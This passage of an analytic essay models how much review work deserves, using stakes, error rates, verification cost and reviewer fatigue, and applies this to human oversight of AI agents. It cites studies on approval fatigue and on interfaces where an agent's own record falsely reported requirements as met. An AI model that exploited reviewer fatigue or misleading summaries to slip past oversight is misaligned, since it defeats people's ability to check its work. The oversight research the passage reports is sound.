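Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner later found weaker effects in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), which repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 participants in all. They mostly found that some workers gave less under control, but usually not enough to cancel out the benefit of the minimum. The game also differs from monitoring because the employer restricts what workers can do instead of checking what they have done, and workers don't risk losing a job or bonus.

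Daniel Nagin and three colleagues studied monitoring in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), a field experiment at a company whose call-centre workers raised money. Workers earned more when they recorded more pledges, which gave them a reason to record false ones. The company called back people who had supposedly pledged but not paid. During the experiment, it varied how many of the false pledges it reported to its call centres, so workers saw different levels of monitoring while the researchers could still observe the cheating.

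A significant share of workers cheated more when they saw less monitoring, whereas they should have cheated less if monitoring had mainly caused resentment. A substantial proportion didn't respond to the change, and the differences between workers were related to how well they thought the company treated them. This fits a workforce in which monitoring deters some people and has little effect on others. An employer who can't tell the two groups apart has to set the level of monitoring for the first, and so also pays for checks on people in the second that don't change their behaviour.

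## How stakes, error rates, novelty and verification cost move the optimum

When a worker's error rate doesn't depend on being watched, the exponential detection law gives an optimal checking time of

v* = κ·ln(q(c − R)/κ),

or zero if the logarithm is negative. The stakes are the avoidable loss, c − R. The mean search time κ measures how hard the work is to verify. An analyst who faces an error rate of 10%, an avoidable loss of 590 minutes and a κ of 5 minutes should check each report for 12.3 minutes.

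### Stakes and error rates

Multiplying the avoidable loss by any factor lengthens the optimal check by κ times the natural logarithm of that factor. With κ = 5, doubling the loss adds 3.5 minutes and a tenfold increase adds 11.5 minutes, regardless of its initial size.

| Avoidable loss (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) | Reports with an escaped error | Avoidable loss that remains per report (minutes) |
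|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0.8 | 8.5% | 5 |
| 590 | 12.3 | 0.85% | 5 |
| 5,900 | 23.9 | 0.085% | 5 |
| 59,000 | 35.4 | 0.0085% | 5 |

When the stakes rise a hundredfold, from 590 to 59,000 minutes, the analyst should read nearly three times as much, which cuts escaped errors to a hundredth. The last column stays the same because the escape rate is κ divided by the avoidable loss, c − R, so the product of the two is always κ. When the avoidable loss is below κ/q, here 50 minutes, the analyst shouldn't check at all.

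This slow growth depends on the exponential law. Under the curve with a falling find rate, 1 − 1/(1 + v/κ), the best checking time is κ·(√(q(c − R)/κ) − 1). At an avoidable loss of 590 minutes, this is still about 12 minutes, but at 59,000 minutes it is 167 minutes, compared with 35 under the exponential law. Very high stakes can therefore justify very long checks when some errors are subtle.

The formula multiplies the error rate by the avoidable loss, so a tenfold rise in either lengthens the check by the same amount. Higher stakes reduce the share of finished reports with an escaped error, but a higher error rate leaves that share at 0.85%.

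In Lijo's experiment, the share of all-or-nothing reviews that covered every line rose with the error rate. At an error rate of 2%, three-quarters of these reviews included no lookups. At 5%, just above the break-even rate, 54% covered every line, and from 10% upwards all of them did. The average number of lookups therefore rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the formula predicts, even though hardly any individual review followed the formula.

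People's monitoring seems to follow the stakes less closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. Practitioners said they check an agent's actions more closely when the task is important or the consequences are serious, but that trust and time pressure also affect how closely they check.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. The 65 who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved agents' actions without close review more often than the others, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. This is the opposite of what the formula implies if everything else is equal. The sample was not random, and the survey can't show why they did so. These developers may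 use agents more or rely on other safeguards.

In the same survey, how much autonomy an agent received depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and average differences between activities such as testing and planning for only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% could include variation from developers adjusting to the task in their own ways.

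### Irreversible and heavy-tailed losses

Suppose the invoice office can pay a new supplier $10,000 for an order that will earn the office $500 if the supplier is genuine. There is a 2% chance that the supplier is a fraud and the office loses the money. Paying today earns 0.98 × $500 − 0.02 × $10,000 = $290 on average. If the office waits until tomorrow, the bank can verify the supplier, but the office loses a $50 discount for early payment. It then pays only if the supplier is genuine, and earns 0.98 × $450 = $441 on average.

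If the bank could reverse a fraudulent payment for $20, paying today would be worth about $490 and waiting would be a mistake. Because the payment is irreversible, the escape cost is $10,000 instead of $20. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the decision whether to develop a natural area. When people expect to learn more later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, and if they ignore it they will take irreversible steps too readily.

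Irreversible actions may be few enough to check individually. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its AI model Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents, such as running a command or sending a message, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude judged each action on its own, and a reversible action may still do damage before anyone notices it.

Losses can also be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large ones make up much of the average. Suppose that 99 in 100 escaped errors cost 100 minutes each and the other costs 50,000. The average is 599 minutes, so the analyst should again check for 12.3 minutes. But an office with 50 past escapes on record has a 60% chance of never having seen a large one. In that case, it would estimate the escape cost at 100 minutes and check for only 2.9 minutes.

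The estimate can be unreliable even with good records. Heavy-tailed losses are often modeled with the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x minutes is (100/x)^α if the smallest loss is 100 minutes. The average loss is then 100α/(α − 1), which is 600 minutes when α is 1.2 and 2,100 when α is 1.05. Few offices could use their own records to tell these two values of α apart. But the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the average loss, so it rises only from 12.3 minutes to 18.7. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the formula gives no answer unless something limits the largest loss. A spending limit or a backup may then be more useful than more checking, because it limits the loss from errors that nobody finds.

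Averaging also gives one loss of 60,000 minutes the same weight as a hundred losses of 600 minutes. An office that would go bankrupt after the single large loss should give it more weight and check for longer.

### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British safety law uses a different stopping rule. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers call reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The usual interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an unsupported roadway fell. Lord Justice Asquith said the employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The employer must prove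 the disproportion.

The law doesn't define "gross" numerically. Guidance from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, mentions factors proposed at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. These would allow costs of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

If D is the factor, the supervisor stops when another minute of checking avoids only 1/D minutes of expected loss. The checking time becomes

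κ·ln(D·q(c − R)/κ) = v* + κ·ln D,

and the share of work with an escaped error falls to q†/D. With D = 3, the analyst reads for 17.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 0.28% of reports contain an escaped error instead of 0.85%. The extra 5.5 minutes avoid 3.3 minutes of expected loss, so they cost 2.2 minutes more than they save. With D = 10, the extra reading costs 7 minutes more than it saves.

The case for the marginal rule is that time spent past v* could do more good elsewhere. If the analyst spent those 5.5 minutes on a similar report that nobody had read, they would avoid an expected loss of 39 minutes, about twelve times as much as by continuing past v*. Also, if the escape cost already includes every harm at its full value, the factor D counts some of that harm twice.

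The case for gross disproportion is strongest when the estimate of the loss is likely to be too low. If the true avoidable loss is three times the estimate, a factor of three produces the right amount of checking. Losses are often underestimated when they are heavy-tailed or involve deaths and injuries, which are hard to price. Fairness is another argument for the factor, because the employer who pays for a precaution usually isn't the person who would be hurt without it, and the factor leaves less room to trade that person's safety for savings. The marginal rule seems better for an invoice office, whose losses are frequent and easy to price, and gross disproportion for a mine or a nuclear plant.

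Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. These correspond roughly to the factors that determine the optimal level of monitoring. Risk covers the chance of an error and the cost of missing it, an autonomous system can do more damage before anyone looks, and context affects how easily a person can spot a mistake. But the article doesn't specify how much oversight a given risk justifies. It is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

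Article 14 does not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

### Verification cost

A rise in κ has two opposing effects. The analyst needs more time to reach any given catch rate, which lengthens the check, but each minute also finds fewer errors, which makes checking less worthwhile. The derivative of v* with respect to κ is

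ln(q(c − R)/κ) − 1,

which is positive while κ is below q(c − R)/e and negative above it, where e is about 2.718. With an error rate of 10% and an avoidable loss of 590 minutes, checking time peaks when κ is 59/2.718, or about 22 minutes. It reaches zero when κ is 59. The repair cost in the table is 10 minutes, so signing a report unread costs 60 minutes on average.

| Mean search time κ (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) | Catch rate | Reports with an escaped error | Expected cost (minutes) |
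|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 98% | 0.17% | 6.1 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 |
| 10 | 17.7 | 83% | 1.7% | 28.7 |
| 21.7 | 21.7 | 63% | 3.7% | 44.4 |
| 40 | 15.5 | 32% | 6.8% | 56.5 |
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 10% | 60.0 |

Review time is therefore a poor guide to review quality. An analyst who sensibly reads for 15.5 minutes may catch 87% of errors if the work is easy to verify (κ = 7.5) but only 32% if it is hard to verify (κ = 40).

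When verification is hard, the analyst can also do the work by hand. If writing a correct report takes 50 minutes, using the AI system stops being worthwhile once κ is above about 28, well below the level at which checking does. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

#### Interfaces that make checking easier

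A better display of an agent's work should lower κ. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, the optimal check would shorten from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and an analyst who adjusted to it would also halve the escape rate.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested new displays of an agent's steps in three studies with 12 participants each. All three used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that shows users a record of what its agent does in a web browser. In the first study, participants used the existing display and often missed small errors. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and participants and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts.

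The researchers then compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A list of the task's requirements, with evidence that the agent had met each one, worked best but took the longest to read.

The final study tested an interface that combined this list with the agent's assumptions and links to the relevant steps. Each participant judged four results with the old interface and four with the new one, and half of the results were wrong.

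| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per result | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when the participant recognised a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when the participant accepted a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. The four-percentage-point difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, and that both extra correct judgements came from accepting correct results. With so few participants, the estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the effect on speed includes the possibility of no effect.

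The participants seem to have used the easier search to save time rather than to catch more errors. The display may have encouraged this, because it put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent's own record listed as met, even when the record was false. A display like this can lower κ for most errors but raise it for those the agent has misreported.

Two other interfaces improved both speed and accuracy. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered questions about ten recorded runs of a coding agent. With a visual display, they were right 95% of the time and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary text log. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants were right 93% of the time instead of 80%, and were 38% faster. The type of question probably explains much of the difference from Magentic-UI's results. In these two studies the answer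 was in the record of the run, whereas Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether the agent's final answer was true, and the record could be misleading about that.

### Novelty

When work is unfamiliar rather than routine, the worker probably makes more errors, the supervisor is less sure how many, the reviewer catches a smaller share of them, and each check reveals more about future work.

A higher error rate lengthens the check. Uncertainty about the error rate, q, makes no difference to a single check of fixed length, because the expected cost is proportional to q and so depends only on its average. If a new AI system is equally likely to make errors in 1% or 19% of its reports, the average is 10%, and the analyst should read the first report for 12.3 minutes, just as if the rate were known to be 10%.

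Uncertainty about the error rate matters once the analyst can use the result of one check to decide how long to read the next report. If the first check finds an error, the chance that the system has the higher error rate rises from 50% to 95%. The expected error rate becomes 18%, and the analyst should read the second report for 15.3 minutes. If the first check finds nothing, the expected rate falls to 9.2% and the best reading time to 11.9 minutes.

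This learning can justify checks that would fail the break-even test on a single report. Suppose a new kind of report has a 95% chance of an error rate of 0.1% and a 5% chance of an error rate of 10%. The average is 0.6%, below the break-even rate of 0.85%, so an analyst who expected only one such report should sign it unread. But if 1,000 are coming, knowing the rate in advance would save an expected 2,100 minutes or so (0.05 × 1,000 × 41.7), because checking saves 41.7 minutes per report when the rate is 10%. Reading the first fifty reports for 15 minutes each takes only 750 minutes, and at the 10% rate they would contain about five errors.

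Novelty can also shorten the best check by making errors harder to find. If it doubles both the error rate and the mean search time, to 20% and 10 minutes, the best checking time also doubles, to 24.7 minutes. But if an unfamiliar error takes 110 minutes to find on average, the best check lasts only 7.7 minutes, even with the doubled error rate. That check catches 7% of errors, so a clean result is almost no evidence about the worker. When errors are this hard to find, checking is less useful both for catching them and for learning about the worker, and it may be better to get a reviewer who knows the subject.

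Lessons from familiar work may not carry over to new work either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time and not treating its record in one class as evidence for another. For automated research in which one program generates ideas and another filters them, *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) shows that the filter must accept a smaller share of wrong ideas as the easy discoveries run out.

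#### How approval habits change with experience

If an agent turns out to be reliable, its users should check it less as they get to know it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had to approve each action by default, but they could let it proceed without asking. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let all actions be approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and instead intervene when something looks wrong. Some of the change may only reflect users getting around to altering the default settings.

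Knowledge of the task has a similar effect. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the agent took about five actions per instruction from users whom Claude rated as novices at the task and about twelve per instruction from experts. Experts can probably tell more quickly whether the result is right, and they may give instructions that leave less room for error.

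Repetition also seems to make each check worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for a single action but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. The high approval rate could be correct if nearly all the actions are harmless, so the company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

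Fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next one is harmless, so a tester might sensibly pay less attention. But reading a command takes seconds, and κ is so low that the loss from a dangerous command should easily justify reading it. Testers knew the projects weren't their own, which may have lowered their catch rate. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing these approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Salerno and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their interviews and advise against treating repeated approvals as a sign of what users want, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

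### Prevention

The office can also spend money on preventing errors, for example by giving the worker clearer instructions or better source files. Joseph Juran, an engineer whose *Quality Control Handbook* first appeared in 1951, described the trade-off with a curve. As the share of defect-free products rises, failures cost less, but prevention and inspection cost more, and their cost rises very steeply near perfection. The total cost is U-shaped, and the best level of quality is at its lowest point, where some defects remain.

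Philip Crosby, who had promoted a "zero defects" programme at an American missile maker in the 1960s, rejected this in *Quality Is Free* (1979). He argued that doing a job right the first time is always cheaper than dealing with the consequences of doing it wrong, so the right number of defects is zero. He also argued that if a firm announces that a 1% defect rate is acceptable, its staff will treat 1% as the goal and stop looking for the causes of defects.

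The economic part of the disagreement is about how much effort it takes to prevent the last few errors. Suppose that each halving of the analyst's 10% error rate takes b minutes of preparation per report. When checking is worthwhile, halving the error rate saves κ·ln 2 = 3.5 minutes of checking, plus a little repair time. If b is well above 3.5, prevention isn't worthwhile. If b is below 3.5, prevention should continue at least until checking is no longer worthwhile, and stop when the error rate reaches b/(c·ln 2).

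| Cost of halving the error rate (minutes) | Best error rate before checking | Prevention (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Total expected cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0 | 12.3 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 0.48% | 8.8 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 3.2 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.024% | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 |

The less time prevention takes, the closer the optimal number of errors moves to zero, and at some point prevention replaces checking altogether. The optimum never reaches zero in this example because each further halving of errors takes the same amount of time. But some kinds of prevention eliminate an error completely. If a program that took three minutes' work per report copied the figures from the source files and ruled out every error, the total would be three minutes and the optimal number of errors would be zero.

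In the 1988 edition of his handbook, Juran redrew the curve for modern processes so that perfection had a finite cost and total cost could be lowest at zero defects. Crosby's claim that zero defects is always best goes further, because it requires that preventing the last error costs less than the error itself. That condition is more plausible for copied figures than for judgements, and more plausible when a one-time fix serves thousands of reports than when it serves ten.

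The table below gives the effect of each factor when the others stay the same, under the exponential detection law.

| Change | Best checking time | Share of work with an escaped error | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Longer, by κ times the logarithm of the increase | Falls in proportion | The avoidable loss is above κ/q |
| Loss becomes irreversible | Longer, and before the action | Falls | Reversal would have cost less than the loss |
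| Heavier tail of losses | Longer | Falls | The average loss rises but stays finite |
| Gross-disproportion factor D | Longer, by κ·ln D | Falls to q†/D | q is above q† |
| Higher error rate | Longer | Unchanged | q is above q† |
| Harder verification | Longer | Rises | κ is below q(c − R)/e |
| Even harder verification | Shorter, then zero | Rises until it equals q | κ is above q(c − R)/e |
| Less certain error rate, single job | Unchanged | Unchanged on average | The average error rate is the same |
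| Less certain error rate, many similar jobs | Longer on the early jobs | Falls on the early jobs | The results could change later checking |
| Cheaper prevention | Shorter, then zero | Falls only once q is below q† | Prevention costs less than the checking and repairs it saves |

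## Dividing limited reviewer time

An analyst with one report to sign can keep reading as long as each extra minute prevents a loss worth more than that minute. With eighty reports and an eight-hour day, the analyst may run out of time before reading all of them that thoroughly. Time spent on one report then has to be weighed against the loss it could have prevented on another.

### Equal marginal returns

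Suppose report i has error rate qᵢ and gets vᵢ minutes of review, and the analyst has T minutes in total. Leaving repair time aside, the avoidable loss that remains after review is

Σ qᵢ·(c − R)·(1 − s(vᵢ)).

The analyst wants to make this as small as possible while the times add up to T. The standard method for such problems adds a term μ·(Σ vᵢ − T), where μ is a number known as a Lagrange multiplier, and sets the derivative with respect to each vᵢ to zero. For every report that gets any time, this gives

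qᵢ·s′(vᵢ)·(c − R) = μ.

The left side is the loss avoided by the last minute spent on a report. Because μ is the same for all the reports, the last minute on each checked report should avoid the same loss. If the last minute avoided three minutes of loss on one report and only one on another, the analyst could save two minutes of loss by moving a minute from the second report to the first. A report whose first minute would avoid less than μ gets no time.

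The multiplier is the *shadow price* of reviewer time, the loss that one more minute would avoid. If it comes out below one, time isn't scarce and the analyst should stop early. Under the exponential detection law, the best times are

vᵢ = κ·ln(qᵢ(c − R)/(κμ)) = vᵢ* − κ·ln μ,

where vᵢ* is the best time without a limit. A shortage therefore takes the same number of minutes from every report with the same mean search time, not the same percentage. With reports in place of locations, this is Koopman's original search problem.

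Suppose that 40 of the reports have an error rate of 10% and 40 have an error rate of 2%, with κ = 5 and c − R = 590 minutes. Without a limit, they would get 12.3 and 4.3 minutes each, or 665 minutes in all. The analyst has 480 minutes, which is 12 minutes for each pair of one riskier and one safer report. By the formula, the two times differ by 5 × ln(10/2) = 8.0 minutes, so they are 10.0 and 2.0 minutes. The shadow price is

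(0.10 × 590/5) × exp(−10.0/5) ≈ 1.6,

so one more minute of review would avoid about 1.6 minutes of loss. The share of reports with an escaped error rises from 0.85% to 1.35% in both groups.

The table compares this with other ways to spend the same 480 minutes. With no review, the avoidable loss would be 2,832 minutes.

| How the analyst divides 480 minutes | Minutes per 10% report | Minutes per 2% report | Avoidable loss that remains (minutes) |
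|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited times, in order of arrival, until the day ends | 12.3, then 0 | 4.3, then 0 | 1,077 |
| Equal time for every report | 6.0 | 6.0 | 853 |
| Riskier reports only | 12.0 | 0 | 686 |
| Same percentage cut for every report | 8.9 | 3.1 | 652 |
| Equal marginal returns | 10.0 | 2.0 | 636 |

The analyst who gives each report its ideal time does worst, because about 22 reports go out unread. Most of the gain comes from spending more time on the riskier reports. The exact balance matters much less, since cutting every report's ideal time by the same percentage causes only 3% more loss than the best division.

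The shadow price also shows how much a larger or smaller staff would be worth.

| Review time available (minutes) | Minutes per 10% report | Minutes per 2% report | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 322 | 8.0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 480 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 665 | 12.3 | 4.3 | 1.0 |

At a shadow price of 1.6, ten minutes spent resolving a false alarm could have avoided about 16 minutes of loss elsewhere. A report with a 1% error rate passes the ordinary break-even test but should get no time, because its first minute of review avoids only 1.2 minutes of loss, less than the required 1.6. If every check has a fixed length, the analyst can rank items by loss avoided per minute and work down the list, which has the same effect as raising the threshold for single items.

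### Learning where the time is needed

To divide the time, the supervisor has to know how the tasks differ. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to learn these differences while spending the budget. In the paper, a firm wants to know the average human answer to each of many questions. It has cheap AI predictions and can buy a limited number of human answers to correct them. Estimating these averages is different from catching individual errors, but the division of effort follows the same principle.

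Let A be the variance in the human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. With n human answers, the average squared error of the estimate is A/n, and one more answer reduces it by about A/n². If a question has importance w and each answer costs b, the budget does most good when

w·A/(b·n²)

is equal across questions. The number of answers should therefore be proportional to √(w·A/b), a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. A question with four times the unexplained variance gets twice as many answers.

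Since A is unknown at the start, Ye and colleagues' program buys three answers to every question and estimates A from them. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, then buys the next answer for the question where the adjusted estimate predicts the largest gain for the money. Without the margin, a question whose first three respondents happened to agree would look easy, and the program would buy too few further answers to it.

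In simulations with 100 questions, the program matched the accuracy of an equal split with 18% to 23% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions, it saved at most 4.5% of the answers, and the equal split was more accurate when the budget was below about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question. Much of the trouble came from yes-or-no questions. When the early answers to a question were mostly the same, the program underestimated the variance and collected fewer further answers while its estimate was still poor.

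There was also little to gain on this survey, because the equal split's error was only about 10% higher than that of an allocation based on the true variances. When Ye and colleagues made importance, cost and difficulty vary together, their program's error was up to 40% lower than the equal split's. A supervisor with a few dozen similar tasks may reasonably divide the time equally, while one with thousands of very different tasks has more reason to use early results to allocate later checks.

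### Cost per action

In AI safety, *scalable oversight* means methods for judging whether an AI system's actions are good even when the system is very capable. Some researchers argue that limited reviewer time will be a more common obstacle than actions too subtle for any human to understand, though people often associate the term with the latter. A person could eventually understand almost any single action, such as a change to a large program, but the system takes far too many actions for anyone to study each one for that long. A project therefore has to decide how much review each action gets, and that amount determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can find.

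In the example of the analyst's day, with unlimited time, an error in a report from the riskier group is worth looking for if its mean search time is below 59 minutes. At a shadow price of 1.6, the limit falls to 37 minutes. The analyst could still find an error that takes 50 minutes on average, but the time is better spent on other reports.

On this view, the main purpose of oversight research is to improve review without using more human time. It may also need to reduce delays, which is a separate problem. The shadow price measures how scarce reviewer time is but doesn't account for delay. Even a team with enough reviewers can leave an agent waiting for permission to run a command.

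### Cheap scoring before human review

One way to save reviewers' time is to have an AI system score items first and send only some of them to a person. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, designed such a policy for deciding whether a population of items has a low or a high rate of some property, such as violating a safety rule. For each item, the policy can get an AI score, a human judgement, or an AI score followed by a human judgement if the score leaves enough doubt. It keeps a running total of the evidence for each rate and stops when a total is high enough.

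In their simulations, the rate was either 10% or 20%, and the policy had to keep the chance of a wrong conclusion at or below 1% in each case. Obtaining an item and getting an AI score each cost one unit, and the AI score was right 80% of the time. The table shows how much the policy saved compared with using only humans or only AI, whichever was cheaper.

| Cost of a human judgement | Saving from combining AI and humans |
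|---|---|
| 2 | None |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | None |

When human judgements are cheap, the policy can rely on them, and when they are very expensive, collecting more AI scores works better. Combining the two helps most when human judgements are moderately expensive. With human judgements costing 10 units, the saving rose to 39% when the allowed chance of a wrong conclusion fell to 0.01%. The simulations assume that human judgements are always correct and that the AI's error rate is known. Ham and colleagues also give a version that estimates the AI's accuracy from a pilot sample, but the pilot adds to the cost.

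An analyst can estimate a rate without finding every bad item. Scores help an analyst who wants to catch errors by separating riskier reports from safer ones. Suppose a free AI scorer flags 80% of the reports that contain an error and 20% of those that don't. It would divide the eighty reports as follows.

| Group | Average number of reports | Error rate | Best review time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
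| 10% group, flagged | 10.4 | 31% | 18.0 |
| 10% group, not flagged | 29.6 | 2.7% | 5.8 |
| 2% group, flagged | 8.5 | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| 2% group, not flagged | 31.5 | 0.5% | 0 |

These reviews take 451 minutes on average, so the shortage disappears. The remaining avoidable loss falls from 636 minutes to 337. The gain would be smaller if the scorer mostly flagged errors that the analyst would have found quickly anyway.

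### Rare errors

So far the mean search time has stayed at five minutes whatever the error rate. In practice, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found the same pattern with baggage scans, medical images and driving hazards.

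Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that specialists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers in ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers when a much larger share of the cases had cancer.

Some of this may be sensible, because the optimal check is also shorter when errors are rare. Under the exponential law, a searcher for whom it is optimal to stop with 7% of targets missed when the target rate is 50% would have a break-even rate of 3.5%, and so wouldn't search at all at 1%. But people's attention doesn't seem to respond to the stakes as strongly as the formula requires. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity affected people's searches more than reward did when the two conflicted, which is a serious problem when the rare target is a tumour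 or a weapon.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the remedy depends on the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people get used to answering quickly when targets are rare. Letting people correct their last answer reduced the misses, which suggests that many were slips. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention instead.

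Other remedies have mostly had disappointing results. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven, including pairs of searchers and forced slower responses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but they also raised false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that planting known targets and giving people feedback reduced misses, but mainly for the kind of target planted.

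Because of this effect, a better worker improves the final work by less than its lower error rate suggests. At the miss rates in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, cutting the worker's error rate from 50% to 1% reduces missed errors from 3.5% of items to 0.3%. That is a twelvefold reduction, but it would have been fiftyfold if reviewers had still missed only 7% of errors.

The effect is another reason to concentrate review on the riskier work. If the rarity of errors doubled the mean search time for the analyst's 2% reports to ten minutes, the best division of the 480 minutes would be 11.7 minutes for each riskier report and about 20 seconds for each of the others.

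### Tiring reviewers

Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as they do more reviews. Each additional review then takes time and makes later reviews less effective. Suppose one review lowers the catch rate on each of the next 20 reports by two percentage points, and each of those reports carries an expected avoidable loss of 59 minutes. The extra review adds 20 × 0.02 × 59 = 23.6 minutes of expected loss. Reviewing a report with a 2% error rate can avoid at most 11.8 minutes of expected loss, so the analyst would do better to skip it, even if the review took no time. If the order is flexible, the analyst should review the riskiest reports first.

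In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a coding agent whose riskier actions go to a human for approval. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. Each review after that lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the human reviews everything |
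|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than the best rate in all three cases. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to real reviewers, and the result follows from how steeply that curve falls. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe, but not that it does in practice.

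Measurements of fatigue are mixed. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the laboratory evidence to Norman Mackworth, who reported in 1948 that people detect fewer brief signals the longer they watch for them. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of this decline may reflect greater reluctance to report a target rather than a weaker ability to see it.

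*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of working reviewers, analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England. The share of cancers they detected did not fall significantly over 200 consecutive cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% at the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. In one arm of the trial, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both became faster and recalled fewer women, so differences between early and late cases can't explain these changes.

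The estimate is less precise than the size of the study suggests, because fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening detected. Its confidence interval includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of detection over 200 cases. An earlier Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise, found that cancer detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases. It could not count the cancers that the radiologists missed. In another study, airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, found as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

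The mammography experts also chose their own pace and breaks, and knew that a miss could lead to a death. The testers of Anthropic's coding agent, who rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, had much less at stake. A supervisor therefore can't apply a fatigue curve from one kind of work to another, and should measure the catch rate early and late in a session before deciding how much to escalate.

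## Estimating the optimum and the cost of misjudging it

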